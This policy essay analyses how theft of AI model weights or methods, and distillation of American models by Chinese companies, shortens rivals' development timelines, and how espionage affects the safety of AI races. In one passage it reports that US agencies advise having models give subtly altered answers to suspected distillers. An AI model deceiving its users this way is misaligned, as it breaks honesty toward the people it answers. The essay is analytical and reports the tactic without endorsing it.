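Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 June and its successor on 1 December. A Chinese rival trails by seven months, the average in Epoch AI's figures. Without stealing anything, the rival would work out the methods by 1 October, train for three months and match the June model on 1 January. Suppose also that it needs one month to put anything it steals into use, and that it has enough chips except in the last row.

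| What the rival steals | Date of theft | Matches the June model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 1 January | |
| Weights | 1 August | 1 September | 4 months |
| Methods | 1 August | 1 December | 1 month |
| Methods | 1 April | 1 August | 5 months |
| Methods, with no chips free until 1 October | 1 April | 1 January | None |

With the stolen weights, the rival is level with the American company from September until the successor appears in December, when it falls behind again. From January, the stolen model is no better than the one the rival would have trained itself. If the rival has learned nothing from the theft that helps its own research, it will not match the December model until the following July.

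The same theft of weights would save the rival more time if the lead were longer, from one month with a four-month lead to 11 months with a 14-month lead. If the rival could steal every new model on the same schedule, it would match each one after three months instead of seven, for as long as its spy stayed in place.

The last row is the AI equivalent of having a finished bomb design but not yet the plutonium. Some Chinese companies may soon be in this position. Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

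Even then, stolen methods would help if they reduced the computing power a model needs. If a training run would occupy all the rival's chips for six months, a method that halved the computation would save three months. Stolen information about plutonium similarly weakened Western control of uranium ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that controls on information and materials may reinforce each other. A country that restricts chips has more reason to protect methods that reduce the computation needed.

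### Distillation

Chinese companies have already gained from American models, without any known theft of weights, by training their own models on the American models' answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to build 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

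In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes how the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around bans on Chinese customers. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened development and reduced its cost.

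The advisory's dates conflict with the release dates of some of the models it names. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but not in the period the agencies gave.

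The agencies also said that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that, given the timing, Fable 5 as a teacher model probably had no effect on K3. Both claims could be partly right, since Moonshot could have collected the data and gained little from it.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to a US official, Chinese regulators had said at talks in Chengdu in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no concrete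 commitments.

The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk agrees that every AI lab uses it, and wants sanctions only for industrial-scale fraud. This distinction is sensible, and the ministry's defense does not address it, because a company can apply an ordinary technique to data it got by deception.

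It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped China, because the sources disagree and each side had an interest in its answer. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that distillation could let a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not with ten times less, which is roughly the gap some Chinese companies face. The results depend heavily on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8 percent on competition mathematics problems. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent.

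Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important because it mostly helps early in training, and developers now get more of a model's performance from later reinforcement learning. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. On this evidence, distillation seems to help a lot, but the official's claim that it is the main reason is overstated.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both chip restrictions and tighter blocks on distillation. Because both happened at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed, so recent delays like this one don't settle the dispute.

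Distillation also carries a risk of deception, which the Soviets feared in their spies' reports. The American agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and say that Chinese developers already check for such countermeasures. Checking takes time, though testing a batch of answers is much easier than authenticating a bomb design.

Anthropic argues that closing gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company would benefit commercially from both measures, and its forecast is uncertain. If the forecast is right, these measures would also make weights more tempting to steal, because on the timetable above, stolen weights would save 9 to 21 months instead of 4.

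### If the stolen model can do research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants much stricter security at AI companies, is concerned about the theft of future systems with general abilities comparable to people's. He is not worried about older models, and in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness* he asks who cares if somebody steals GPT-4's weights. If a future system could do AI research, a thief could use it to improve their own models, and the benefit might last long after the stolen weights were out of date.

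A stolen AI system that had learned how to run experiments and recognize promising results would have some of the skill that a spy normally can't steal. This weakens the comparison with stolen blueprints and is the best argument against assuming that stolen AI would lose its value over time.

An AI system that does research still needs chips, both to run and to test its ideas. Suppose such a system triples the pace of the victim's research but only doubles the thief's, because the thief has fewer chips. In six months, the victim makes 18 months of progress at the old pace, and the thief makes 12 instead of the six it would have made without the theft. The thief therefore gains six months of progress after half a year and 12 after a full year, even though it keeps falling further behind the victim. If the thief later built an equally good system itself, the gain would stop growing but would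 not disappear.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If chips matter less than good ideas, the thief might keep pace. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from using AI in AI research were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It thought these gains could widen the gap between companies with many chips and those with few, even if the difference in chips stayed the same.

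A theft could also make AI development more dangerous without giving the thief a lasting advantage. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* discusses two mathematical models of technology races. In the first, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the danger is greatest when rivals are hostile, know about each other's progress and are close in the race, since the leader then has little time to spend on safety. In the second, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a close race is sometimes safer than an uneven one, because a hostile rival that is far behind may see cutting corners on safety as its only chance of winning.

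Narrowing the gap is dangerous in only one of the two models, but hostility increases the risk in both. The essay concludes that AI espionage would probably harm safety more than help it, but warns that secrecy could also make dangerous systems harder to recognize. Since the argument rests mainly on hostility, even a theft that saved the thief no time could increase the risk once the victim found out.
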